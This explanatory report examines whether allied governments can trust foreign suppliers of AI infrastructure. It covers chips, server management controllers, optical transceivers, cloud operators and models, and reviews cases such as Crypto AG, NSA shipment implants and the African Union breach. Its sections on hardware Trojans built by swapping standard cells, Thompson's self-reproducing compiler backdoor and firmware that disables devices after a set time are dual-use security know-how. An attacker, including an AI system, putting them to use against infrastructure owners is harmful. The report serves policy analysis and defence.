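# Foreign suppliers in allied AI infrastructure: trust, exclusion and safeguards

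## What does it mean to trust a supplier of AI infrastructure?

AI infrastructure is the equipment and services used to train and run AI models: chips, servers, the links between servers, the networks that connect data centres to their users, and the cloud companies that rent all of this out. Hardly any country makes all of it. A Danish hospital that uses an AI model to summarise patient records may depend on a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan, a server from Texas or Beijing, fibre-optic modules from Suzhou, and a cloud company that must obey American courts.

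A supplier is a company that makes, runs or maintains hardware, networks, cloud services or AI models for others. Maintenance is included because a contractor who logs in from abroad to fix faults can have more access than the manufacturer had. For governments, trusting a supplier means leaving it in a position where it could do serious harm before anyone noticed. Buyers do this all the time, mostly because they have no alternative. Nobody can inspect the billions of transistors on a finished chip, and a buyer who managed to read every line of a router's software would have to start again after the next update.

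A supplier becomes a political problem when it may have to obey a foreign government. Most of the debate so far has been about Chinese companies, but some of America's allies now have doubts about American ones too.

### The layers of an AI system

Chips are the bottom layer of AI infrastructure. Most AI runs on accelerators, processors that carry out many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that allied countries buy, AMD, Google and Amazon design others, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. A manufacturer can tamper with a chip only before it leaves the factory. The designer can often change how the chip behaves after it is sold, because the designer writes and usually updates the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.

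An AI server combines accelerators with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Dell and Supermicro in the United States, Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, and Lenovo in China build them. Most servers also contain a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets technicians restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processors are off. Anyone who takes over that controller can work beneath the operating system, at a level the owner's security software does not monitor.

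Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working together, so the links inside the data centre carry heavy traffic. Switches direct this traffic, and an optical transceiver at each end of a fibre turns electrical signals into light and back. Allied data centres probably depend on Chinese companies more for transceivers than for any other layer of their infrastructure. Chinese companies provide nearly two thirds of the world's supply, according to an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that The Next Web reported in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* (2026). Two of them, Innolight and Eoptolink, hold more than 60% of the market for the modules AI clusters use, which run at 800 gigabits a second or faster.

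The modules are less Chinese than those figures suggest. The same article lists chips inside them from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and optical chips from America's Lumentum and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Chinese makers can meet little of their own need for some advanced optical parts, as Kwon (2026) notes in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, so each side could hurt the other by stopping deliveries.

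The networks outside the data centre include those of mobile and fixed-line operators, the exchange points where these meet, and submarine cables. The main equipment makers include Ericsson and Nokia in Europe, Huawei and ZTE in China, Samsung in South Korea and Cisco in the United States. A mobile network has a radio part, made up of masts and antennas, and a core, which checks who each user is and decides where traffic goes. Control of the core gives access to the whole network rather than just the area served by one mast, although newer designs move some core functions out towards the masts, which makes this distinction less clear. Operators often hire the equipment maker to manage the network too, which gives it standing remote access.

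A cloud service rents out computing power on machines that the customer never sees. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market in allied countries, and Alibaba and Huawei are the large Chinese providers. In an ordinary set-up, the cloud company's administrators can copy a customer's disks, read the memory of a running machine or close the account. A customer who has checked every hardware maker still has to trust these administrators and the courts that can give them orders.

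The model is the top layer. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access over the network, so they see what customers send and can cut off their access. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish weights for anyone to download. A downloaded model sends no data to its developer unless someone builds it into a system that does, but it keeps any behavior it learned in training.

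At other layers the buyer fears the supplier, but at the model layer the supplier can also be at risk. A company that places its weights in someone else's data centre could lose its most valuable secret to the people who run the building and the machines.

As a rough rule, whoever controls a lower layer has some control over everything above it. Encryption is the main exception. A transceiver that handles only encrypted data can lose or delay that data, but its maker learns little from it.

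### Spying, sabotage and withdrawal of service

The fear people name first about a supplier is spying, which means copying data that passes through its equipment or is stored there. In an AI data centre, this includes users' questions and documents, training data and model weights. Encryption protects much of this data, except where a machine has to decrypt it for processing.

Sabotage means secretly altering or breaking something. A saboteur might plant malware, corrupt the results of a calculation or switch off a network during a crisis. A clean record does less to rule out sabotage than spying, because an attacker can prepare sabotage years ahead and use it once.

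A supplier withdraws service openly, by no longer sending spare parts and security updates or, if it is a cloud company, by closing the customer's account. This requires no secret access and works if the customer cannot easily switch suppliers. The supplier's own government may order the withdrawal, but a third country's sanctions can also force it on a company that wants to keep delivering. The natural remedy is a second supplier, but that does not protect against spying and may even make it easier, since a spy then has two sets of equipment to target.

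Officials usually group these fears together. In August 2026, people familiar with the plan told Reuters that Washington was preparing to bar new models of Chinese transceivers to prevent data theft, malware and disruption of service (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, likewise lists interruption of an essential service alongside data theft for espionage or profit, in wording quoted by PV Tech (*EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers*). A ban may address one of these risks well but not another. For instance, cutting off a dominant supplier to prevent a future loss of service causes some of that loss sooner.

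### A flaw in the product and a state behind its maker

A flaw is a mistake. For example, a programmer might forget to limit the length of a password field, which could let an attacker take over the machine. Every supplier ships flaws, but testers can find many of them, and an update usually repairs them.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a product that its owner does not know of or has not agreed to. Outsiders can find it nearly impossible to tell a backdoor from an accidental flaw, because a careful designer would make it look like a mistake, and in sloppy code it would be one of many apparent mistakes.

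A state's influence over a supplier depends on who owns the company, what its home laws demand and whether its courts would protect it if it refused an order, so laboratory tests of the product cannot detect it. European officials call the resulting danger non-technical risk. The European Commission now argues that supply chain security depends on the supplier as well as on the technical security of the product, and singles out dependence and foreign interference. Under its proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act (CSA2), non-technical risk would include the likelihood that a foreign state could get a supplier to disrupt a service or conceal vulnerabilities in a product, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026).

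A high-risk supplier is one a government has judged open to harmful influence by a foreign state. The judgement can rest on circumstances alone. *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, by the law firm CMS, lists criteria in the draft that include laws or practices on reporting vulnerabilities early, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers whom the state supports or tolerates. If a company has to tell its government about an accidental flaw before it tells its customers, the government gets a way in without anyone having to build a backdoor, and keeps it until the flaw is repaired.

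This approach can seem unfair because it condemns companies for what they might do. Huawei denies spying for the Chinese state, as Aaj News reports in *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices*, but a company in its position cannot prove that it would refuse a future order. The argument for acting anyway is that waiting for proof of harm would be too late, because replacing a network takes years and an update can change a product overnight.

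American regulators have reasoned this way for some time. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) revoked the operating authority of the American arms of China Telecom and China Unicom in 2021 and 2022. As the agency recounts in *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026), it found that the companies had numerous opportunities to "access, monitor, store, disrupt, and/or misroute" American communications, and that the Chinese government could direct them to do so. This finding rested on the companies' access and the government's control over them, so it would hold even if neither company had ever misused that access.

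A supplier from a friendly country is not necessarily safe. Foreign intelligence services break into products from every country, and a flaw is enough, even without the supplier's help. Assessing a foreign government's influence over a supplier helps a buyer judge whether the supplier might help an attacker, but not how well it builds its products.

### Keeping a supplier out, or keeping it in check

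Governments that distrust a supplier have two broad ways to respond. The first is exclusion, a legal or contractual bar on buying, installing or keeping the supplier's products. The second is to use technical safeguards, which limit what the supplier can see or do while its products stay in use. Examples include encrypting traffic before it reaches the equipment and letting the supplier's engineers in only under supervision.

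Many policies combine exclusion with safeguards. ENISA (2024), the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts eight strategic and eleven technical measures in the EU's 5G toolbox, a set of measures for fifth-generation mobile networks agreed in 2020. Member states agreed to restrict high-risk suppliers and, where necessary, exclude them from critical parts of the network such as the core, Computer Weekly reported. The FCC went further with the Chinese carriers, concluding that no safeguards would meet its concerns.

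Exclusion also comes in degrees. A government can stop new purchases and leave old equipment running, or it can order operators to remove the old equipment, which costs far more. It also has to decide whether to exclude a company's products or everything made in certain places. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment and services that security agencies have judged an unacceptable risk. For years it listed named companies, but in December 2025 it began to add whole categories of foreign-made goods. *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, traces this change. The wording is neutral between countries, but people in the trade widely understand China to be the target, according to *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

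Transceivers show why it matters whether a ban is based on the supplier or the place of manufacture. Innolight and other leading Chinese makers have expanded production in Thailand and Malaysia, and by 2025 their plants outside China could meet American demand, as Wallstreetcn reported in *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*. A ban on goods made in China would not cover modules from those plants, but a ban on Innolight would cover the ones it makes there. A ban on all foreign-made transceivers would cover all of them, along with modules that an American company designs at home and assembles abroad, even though no government has called that company a high-risk supplier.

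### Why allies have a problem of their own

Because allies share secrets, one country's choice of supplier can expose its allies' secrets as well as its own.

Suppose one government passes a satellite image to a partner, whose officials store it, discuss it by phone and send it on to a military base. If a hostile state can get into any of the systems they use, it can obtain the image and perhaps also learn how good the first government's satellites are. The first government had no say in choosing the equipment and may not even know who made it, while the partner kept whatever it saved by choosing the cheaper bid. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm from a decision that falls on someone other than the person who made it.

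Two groups of countries matter most here. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have shared intercepted communications since the years after the Second World War. NATO is an alliance of 32 North American and European countries that have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

Some purchases expose more than others. A Huawei antenna on a city roof may reveal who calls whom, or which phones have gathered near a base, and armed forces rely on civilian networks for much of their transport and supply. The antenna does not give access to an ally's intelligence files, because governments encrypt classified material and usually keep it on separate networks.

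AI increases how much allies can lose through one another. A ministry that runs a model over shared intelligence brings material that used to sit in many separate files into one data centre. If an American company places a model's weights in a partner country, the model itself may be the secret that needs protecting. The US government has therefore begun to discuss AI suppliers with its partners, as well as telecoms suppliers, including through Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on secure AI supply chains.

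### Chronology

- **August 2018:** Australia bars suppliers that are likely to be subject to a foreign government's directions from its 5G networks.
- **January 2020:** EU member states publish the 5G toolbox.
- **July 2020:** Britain orders its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.
- **2021:** The FCC puts equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies on the Covered List, as Reuters recalls in *Trump administration proposes expanding Chinese tech gear crackdown* (2026).
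- **November 2022:** The FCC decides to stop approving new models from those companies.
- **June 2023:** The European Commission names Huawei and ZTE as posing higher risks than other 5G suppliers.
- **December 2025:** The FCC lists foreign-made drones, its first entry by place of production. The United States and partner countries sign the Pax Silica declaration.
- **January 2026:** The European Commission proposes CSA2.
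- **April 2026:** The FCC proposes new limits on carriers linked to the Covered List and raises a possible bar on connecting to data centres that listed companies own, a point that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine sets out in *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026).
- **June 2026:** The FCC moves to bar imports of listed companies' older, already approved models, according to the think tank FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).
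- **August 2026:** Reuters reports the draft US ban on new Chinese optical transceivers.
- **September 2026:** The FCC publishes a rule against devices that contain certain components from Covered List companies. Chinese transceivers escape it, as Lee and Cheng (2026) report in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*.

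## What could a supplier, or the state behind it, do?

To harm a customer through the equipment it supplies, a supplier needs access to that equipment and a way to benefit from the access. Most public debate is about access, but benefiting from it can be harder. For example, a chip that secretly collects data still has to send the data out over a network that someone else may be monitoring. Sabotage and refusal to deliver don't require sending data out.

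### A hidden function in a chip

A hardware Trojan is a small, hidden change to a chip's circuit that does nothing until a trigger arrives, such as a particular sequence of data. It might then give an ordinary program an administrator's powers. The chip's designer could add one, and *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) lists other possible sources: employees, companies that license ready-made circuit blocks, design software, the firms that supply the masks for printing circuits, and the factory.

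The change can be tiny. Designers build digital chips from a library of standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared electron-microscope images of cells from four generations of manufacturing technology, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every generation they found cells that look alike but do different things. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. By swapping such cells, they built a backdoor into a small processor design called Ibex. The backdoor gives a program more privileges than it should have and does not show up in the images. One person with access to the design files on their way to production could make a swap like this without the factory's management knowing.

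Inspection at that level of detail usually destroys the chip, because analysts grind or etch it away, so a buyer can only check a few samples and hope the rest match. Electrical tests from outside leave the chip intact. But they are worse at locating the altered circuit and may need larger samples to keep false alarms down, according to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026).

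A careless attacker would still risk detection. An earlier team had planted swaps without looking for near-identical cells, and the comparison method that Dorschel and colleagues developed caught all of them. More expensive imaging might distinguish some of the near-identical cells, and the researchers did not try electrical tests. Designers can also avoid the ambiguous cells at little cost. These measures protect an honest designer from a dishonest factory employee, but they don't help a customer who distrusts the designer. The researchers see no practical defence against a fully malicious factory.

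The smallest cells were the easiest to confuse. This is a concern for AI accelerators, which use much finer technology than 28 nanometres, although four cell libraries are weak evidence of a trend.

A Trojan built into a chip is fixed, so an update can't remove it, but the attacker can't adapt it either. The attacker may also have to plant it years ahead, without knowing which customer will get which chip.

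### Firmware and its updates

A supplier that writes a device's firmware has an easier job. Well-designed devices accept an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature shows who approved the file, but not that the file is harmless. The supplier already has the key and a way to deliver updates, while a foreign government would have to obtain them through an order to the supplier, theft or an agent on its staff.

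With both, the supplier can make a product harmful long after the buyer tested it, and can target a single customer. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) relies on this reasoning to bar new devices that contain "logic-bearing" parts from companies on the Covered List. Unlike a bracket or a simple resistor, such parts can accept updates, respond to remote signals and activate dormant code. The agency adds that antivirus programs and firewalls are generally not designed to detect malicious logic built into silicon. These points concern what a component maker could do. Several trade associations objected that the category also includes harmless parts.

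How much an attacker gains depends on the device. The most valuable target is probably the baseboard management controller, a small second computer inside a server. Cisco says the management controller in its own servers has "extremely high privileges" over the other devices in the machine.

A malicious update is more likely to be discovered than a malicious chip. An update is a file, so a customer can keep a copy, compare it with another customer's and pay analysts to reverse-engineer it. But makers often encrypt firmware to protect trade secrets, and outsiders can then compare the files but not read them. An owner who finds malicious firmware can often replace it, if someone trustworthy can supply a clean version.

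### Thompson's argument about inspection

A supplier under suspicion may offer to let inspectors read its source code, the human-readable text of its programs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), why such an inspection cannot establish whether the software can be trusted.

Before a computer can run a program, another program called a compiler translates its source code into machine instructions, the binary. Thompson's attack starts by changing the compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the change.

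The next step removes that evidence. A compiler is itself a program, and people usually translate a new version with the old one. Thompson added a second rule, under which the compiler inserts both rules whenever it translates a compiler. After translating this version once, the attacker deletes both rules from the source. The binary puts them back every time someone rebuilds the compiler from the clean source, and the login program keeps its backdoor "with no trace in source anywhere".

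An inspector could examine the binary instead, but only with other programs, which somebody also had to compile. Those programs run on a processor that has its own built-in code. At each level the inspector has to trust some tool, and Thompson expected flaws to be harder to detect at lower levels. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." No modern computer meets that standard, so buyers have to choose whom to trust. Governments do roughly this when they judge suppliers by ownership and home laws.

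Backdoors do not always stay hidden. Thompson really built his, according to thaliaarchi in *Trusting Trust*, and colleagues noticed it because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture also cites a countermeasure from David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, which is to rebuild the suspect compiler with the help of a second, independent one and compare the result with the original, bit by bit. A mismatch would expose the backdoor, unless the second compiler contains the same one. Inspection can therefore prove that a backdoor exists and make one harder to hide, but a clean result proves only that these inspectors, with these tools, found nothing. It proves even less if they never checked that the code they read is the code the supplier ships.

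### Staff who already have access

Customers give a supplier's engineers an account for remote maintenance, so the supplier needs no backdoor. A hostile engineer, or an honest one under pressure from a government, can do whatever the account permits. On a mobile network, this might include changing where traffic goes or copying a list of subscribers. On an AI cluster, it might include reading diagnostic files that contain fragments of the data the machine was processing.

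The customer can record these sessions and open the connection only when there is a fault to repair. The customer is then fairly likely to discover a malicious change if somebody reads and understands the recordings. But a malicious change can look much like a repair, and customers often hire outside engineers because they lack the engineering expertise themselves.

A cloud administrator has broader access and leaves less evidence for the customer to see. The customer's software runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the cloud company's software creates and controls. An administrator can copy the virtual machine's memory from outside it, where the customer's security tools can't detect the copying. That memory includes the keys to any encrypted files in use. Confidential computing aims to prevent this access, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International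 Agreements About AI Development*, caution that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

Only the cloud company is well placed to catch such copying, through its logs and access controls, so a rogue employee takes a considerable risk. If the company itself does the copying, willingly or under a secret order, the customer may never find out.

### Refusing parts or updates

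If customers cannot switch suppliers quickly, refusing to supply them can slow a rival's construction or extract a concession. A supplier can threaten a refusal openly, lift it and repeat it, whereas a backdoor loses most of its value once someone finds it. A supplier can also withhold supplies less openly, by delivering replacements late and blaming a shortage or a slow export licence.

If a supplier stops shipping spare parts, installed machines keep running, but the operator has trouble expanding and, later, making repairs. If the supplier withholds security updates, the equipment also keeps working, but each newly discovered flaw stays open to any attacker. The American regulator, the FCC, faced this problem after it added foreign-made routers to its Covered List in March 2026, because its own rules would have blocked security updates for models already in use. It had to waive those rules,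 and the waivers now run until 2029. A cloud company can cut off a customer much faster, because closing an account takes effect at once.

Refusing to supply American customers would hurt the supplier too. The research firm Cignal AI estimates that Innolight, the largest maker of optical transceivers, does more than 60% of its business with the biggest American cloud companies. Beijing could still choose to accept that loss. Packaging, substrates and simple optical parts often come from China, and Cignal AI expects that Chinese limits on rare earths could cut off components that Western module makers also need. Withholding these parts and materials would therefore hurt even companies that had never bought a Chinese module.

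### Can Beijing order a company to help?

A commercial supplier has little reason to ruin its reputation, so the risk depends largely on whether its government can force it to act. The usual evidence that China can is Article 7 of its 2017 National Intelligence Law. It requires all organisations and citizens, in accordance with the law, to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence agencies" (English version read to a committee by a Canadian member of parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca).

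The law also allows intelligence agencies to request help (Article 14) and their officers to enter restricted premises, question people and collect relevant files or items (Article 16), according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. A firmware signing key would seem to count as a relevant item. Lawfare finds that the law's definition of national security could bring almost any issue, including economic and cultural ones, within intelligence work.

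The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) adopts the strongest reading of Article 7, that it obliges every Chinese person and company, wherever they are, to help steal foreign secrets. Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, rejects this reading, and in the Financial Times called Article 7 "often misunderstood" and Western fears of Communist Party influence over companies overblown. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats that defence as an attempt by the Party's legal authorities to reassure foreigners about a law with "insidious and pervasive power".

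Huawei also reads the law narrowly. In 2018 it gave the FCC a declaration by two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, who argued that Chinese law does not empower the authorities to make companies plant backdoors in telecoms equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that this missed the point, because the Chinese state can pressure a company whether or not a statute allows it.

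Part of the dispute is about the words "in accordance with the law". Defenders read them as a limit, and Article 8 does require intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. But a limit helps a company only if a court will enforce it against the security services. It is also unclear what happens to those who refuse. The authorities may detain or prosecute anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work. *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, WITA's reprint of the Lawfare analysis, points out that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a mere failure to help. Article 7 also does not specify whether a subsidiary in Germany, with German staff, has to obey.

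Clarke has the stronger argument. The text does not mention backdoors, so people who cite it as an order to install them overstate it. But even if China repealed Article 7, a Chinese company would be no safer in refusing the security services. The weakness of Chinese courts against the state is better evidence of risk than the article's wording. Legal compulsion is not unique to China, since American law can also make cloud companies hand over data they hold abroad.

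### A worked example: the optical transceiver

Nearly every port on a data-centre switch holds a transceiver, and a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs almost 18,500 of them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). These transceivers carry all the traffic on the links between machines, so they might seem like an ideal place to spy.

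Traffic enters a module as an electrical signal from the switch. A signal processor cleans it up, a laser turns it into light, and the module at the far end reverses the process. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) points out that this processor is typically American, even in Chinese modules. The module maker's own code mostly runs elsewhere, on a small controller that starts the laser, tracks temperature and light levels, and reports to the switch.

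The management standard from the industry body OIF (2024) describes how the switch and this controller communicate. The switch reads and writes registers, small memory locations that show the module's state or change its settings, and can use them to mute an output, for example. This channel carries too little data for the controller to copy the link's traffic over it, even if it could read that traffic. Lim and Forsythe (2024), in *CMIS Command Data Block (CDB)*, give 2,048 bytes as the largest payload of one management message, and an 800-gigabit link carries that much in about 20 nanoseconds.

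The module also has no outside connection of its own. Operators manage it through the switch, which usually comes from a non-Chinese company, and Cignal AI adds that the module can neither store nor analyse the data passing through it. The firm concludes that there is "no bona fide security risk". To spy on a link, a maker would have to add hardware that picks out valuable fragments and sends them, hidden in ordinary traffic, to someone who can collect them. That is conceivable on an unencrypted link, but it would take far more effort than breaking into a server.

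Firmware is more vulnerable. Lim and Forsythe explain that the standard leaves file signatures, security and encryption to the module's maker, and that some makers may block the switch from reading the firmware back. An operator may then have no independent way to tell what a module is running. The operator does decide when to install each update, because the switch loads it, and the module keeps a second copy to fall back on. The 2024 version of the standard added commands for authenticating a module, which help against counterfeits but not against the genuine manufacturer.

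Malicious firmware could switch off the laser, degrade the signal or report false readings. It might also send malformed data to the switch's management software to try to trigger a flaw there, which would take the attacker from a simple device to a far more powerful one. This last attack depends on a flaw in the switch maker's software, which the switch maker can fix.

Encryption removes most of the remaining spying risk. Large cloud companies often require MACsec, which encrypts data before it reaches the transceiver and decrypts it after it leaves the transceiver at the far end. The transceivers could still reveal how much data flows and when. MACsec also lets the receiver detect and discard any data altered on the way. But encryption can't stop a supplier from disabling its transceivers. Thousands of identical units could carry firmware that shuts them down after a set number of operating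 hours, with no command from outside. The operator would notice within seconds, but might need days to work out whether the cause was an attack or a faulty batch, and longer to find replacements.

This explains much of the disagreement about the proposed American ban among the consultants interviewed in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026). Aman Mahapatra called the transceiver a "comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk thin. Irina Tsukerman pointed to firmware and onboard memory, and listed compromised updates, false diagnostics and delayed replacements as risks. Mahapatra is right about the espionage risk from modules now on sale, but that doesn't settle the risk of disruption, which most of Tsukerman's list concerns.

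### The layers ranked by access

The table ranks the layers by how much a hostile party could see and change if it controlled each one. Remote maintenance has no row of its own because an engineer's account gives about as much access as control of the layer the engineer logs in to.

| Rank | Layer | Access | Main obstacle for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud operator | Nearly everything its customers store or process | The company's own logs and staff |
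| 2 | Server management controller | The whole machine, from beneath the operating system | Owners can isolate the management network |
| 3 | Accelerators and processors | Data and model weights during calculation | Getting the data out unnoticed |
| 4 | Provider of a hosted model | Whatever users send to the model, and its answers | It sees only what users choose to send |
| 5 | Switches, routers and mobile cores | Who communicates with whom, and any unencrypted content | Encryption |
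| 6 | Optical transceivers | One link's traffic, mostly encrypted | No storage and no outside connection |

The ranking in the middle of the table is debatable. A chip designer that also controls firmware updates could belong above the management controller, and a hosted model that an office has connected to its email and files has access to far more information than one that only answers questions.

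Ranking suppliers by their power to withhold goods or services would change the order. The cloud operator would still rank first, but transceiver suppliers would move from last to near the top, because two Chinese companies make most of the fast modules that AI clusters use.

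## What harm from suppliers has been documented?

The best-proven case of a supplier serving foreign spies involves a Swiss company that American and West German intelligence secretly owned. No public case against a Chinese supplier has comparable evidence. Some reports about Chinese suppliers may well be true, but the most serious depend on anonymous sources, and the companies deny them. In the large Chinese break-ins that officials have confirmed, the hackers mostly got in through equipment from suppliers that allied governments trusted.

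### Two operations that documents prove

Crypto AG made machines that governments used to encrypt their messages. Between the Second World War and the start of this century it supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly jointly bought the company in 1970. It sold machines whose encryption the agencies could break. Customers sent their encrypted messages by radio or cable, so the agencies could intercept them without having to smuggle data out of anyone's building.

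Journalists obtained an internal American history of the operation and reported on it in February 2020. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, then read the Swiss services' files and questioned 32 current and former federal employees for its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The committee had no doubt that the American history was authentic, but it found mistakes in the parts about Switzerland.

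Swiss foreign intelligence knew from autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG, but did not expose them. It collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines too, and later did this with American consent. It also failed to tell the responsible minister, according to a translated summary in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop before establishing who owned it. The public did not see proof of the ownership until fifty years after the purchase.

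Judging Crypto AG by its home country would have misled buyers further. The GPDel points out that Swiss companies benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive cover for foreign intelligence services. It believes that Switzerland's own authorities never received weak machines, partly because they could check the designs or even influence them. It considers this kind of access possible only with suppliers that develop and build their devices in Switzerland.

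In the second operation, America's National Security Agency (NSA) tampered with equipment on its way to customers, which did not require a supplier's help. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article by the head of an NSA unit, describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers and took them to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", which later contact the agency over the internet, then repacked the devices and sent them on. In one case a beacon contacted the agency after several months, and the agency used it to explore the network around the device. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the article to journalists in 2013.

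The author called these "some of the most productive operations" of the NSA's hacking division, but did not say how many there were or name any victims. News reports named Cisco as one of the manufacturers. Cisco replied that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked. Nothing in the article suggests that any manufacturer knew about the implants. A customer could therefore have picked an honest supplier, read its source code and still received a bugged router.

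### Three reports that the companies dispute

In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent large amounts of data to servers in Shanghai between midnight and 2 a.m. every night for five years. China had paid for the $200 million building, and Huawei had supplied most of its computer systems. Le Monde's sources said an African Union computer scientist noticed the traffic in January 2017. The organisation then bought new servers, turned down a Chinese offer to configure them, and found microphones in desks and walls.

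China's ambassador called the report of spying on the African Union (AU) "preposterous and absurd" (DW, *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'*, 2018). Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, called the allegations totally false. Standing beside China's foreign minister in Beijing, he added that the AU handled no secret defence files and so had little to spy on (Africanews, 2018).

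The data theft from the African Union headquarters probably happened. Several insiders described it to Le Monde, and the Financial Times reported its own confirmation within days. Faki's denial is weak evidence against it, since he had reason to protect a donor and argued mostly about motive. But nobody has shown how the data got out. Le Monde reported backdoors but gave no technical evidence, and New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) concludes that there is no public evidence of any. Charles Clancy, a former NSA researcher, told the US Congress that China's military could have installed its own tools without the supplier's knowledge.

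Huawei's denial is hard to rely on. The company told the BBC that the data centre facilities it supplied had no storage or data transfer functions, but its website had described a system that put "all computing and storage resources" in the African Union's central data centre. Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute pointed out that passage in 2018. The discrepancy does not show that Huawei was an accomplice.

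The African Union suffered another breach after installing new servers. In January 2020 it discovered that intruders had been copying footage from its security cameras and hiding the transfers in ordinary daytime network traffic. In *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, Chan identifies the suspects as Bronze President, a hacking group allegedly based in China, and finds no clear link to the earlier theft. China denied involvement in both incidents.

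Bloomberg's reporting on Supermicro, a Californian server maker, is more dramatic but has less support. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had bribed or pressured factory managers in China to add tiny spy chips to the company's motherboards, the main circuit boards in its servers. It said Apple and Amazon had found the chips and told the FBI. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the denials, SecurityWeek reported. An outside audit found no malicious components on the boards (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*).

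Bloomberg's reporters returned to the subject three years later. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, described three incidents:

- In 2010 the Pentagon found thousands of servers sending military network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine.
- In 2014 Chinese hackers got into Intel's network through one server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
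- In 2015 the FBI warned companies about an extra chip on one manufacturer's boards.

They cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials on the wider federal scrutiny of Supermicro, which included an FBI counterintelligence inquiry that began around 2012. Supermicro (2021) answered that neither the government nor any customer had ever contacted it about such investigations. It also quoted the NSA as saying that the agency could not confirm that one of the incidents had ever occurred.

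Readers who knew the field disagreed about the new article. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, treated the hacking as a fact that Washington had tried to keep secret, whereas Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was unconvinced. An FBI inquiry is plausible, but it would show only that agents were suspicious, not what they found. The Intel story is also plausible, because it requires only a poorly protected website. Supermicro concedes that an Intel employee once raised a question, which it says it could not verify, and that it has since replaced its old update sites with more secure ones. The spy chip is the weakest claim, because a chip soldered to a board would still be there to find, security companies had every reason to look for one, and nobody has produced one in the eight years since the first article.

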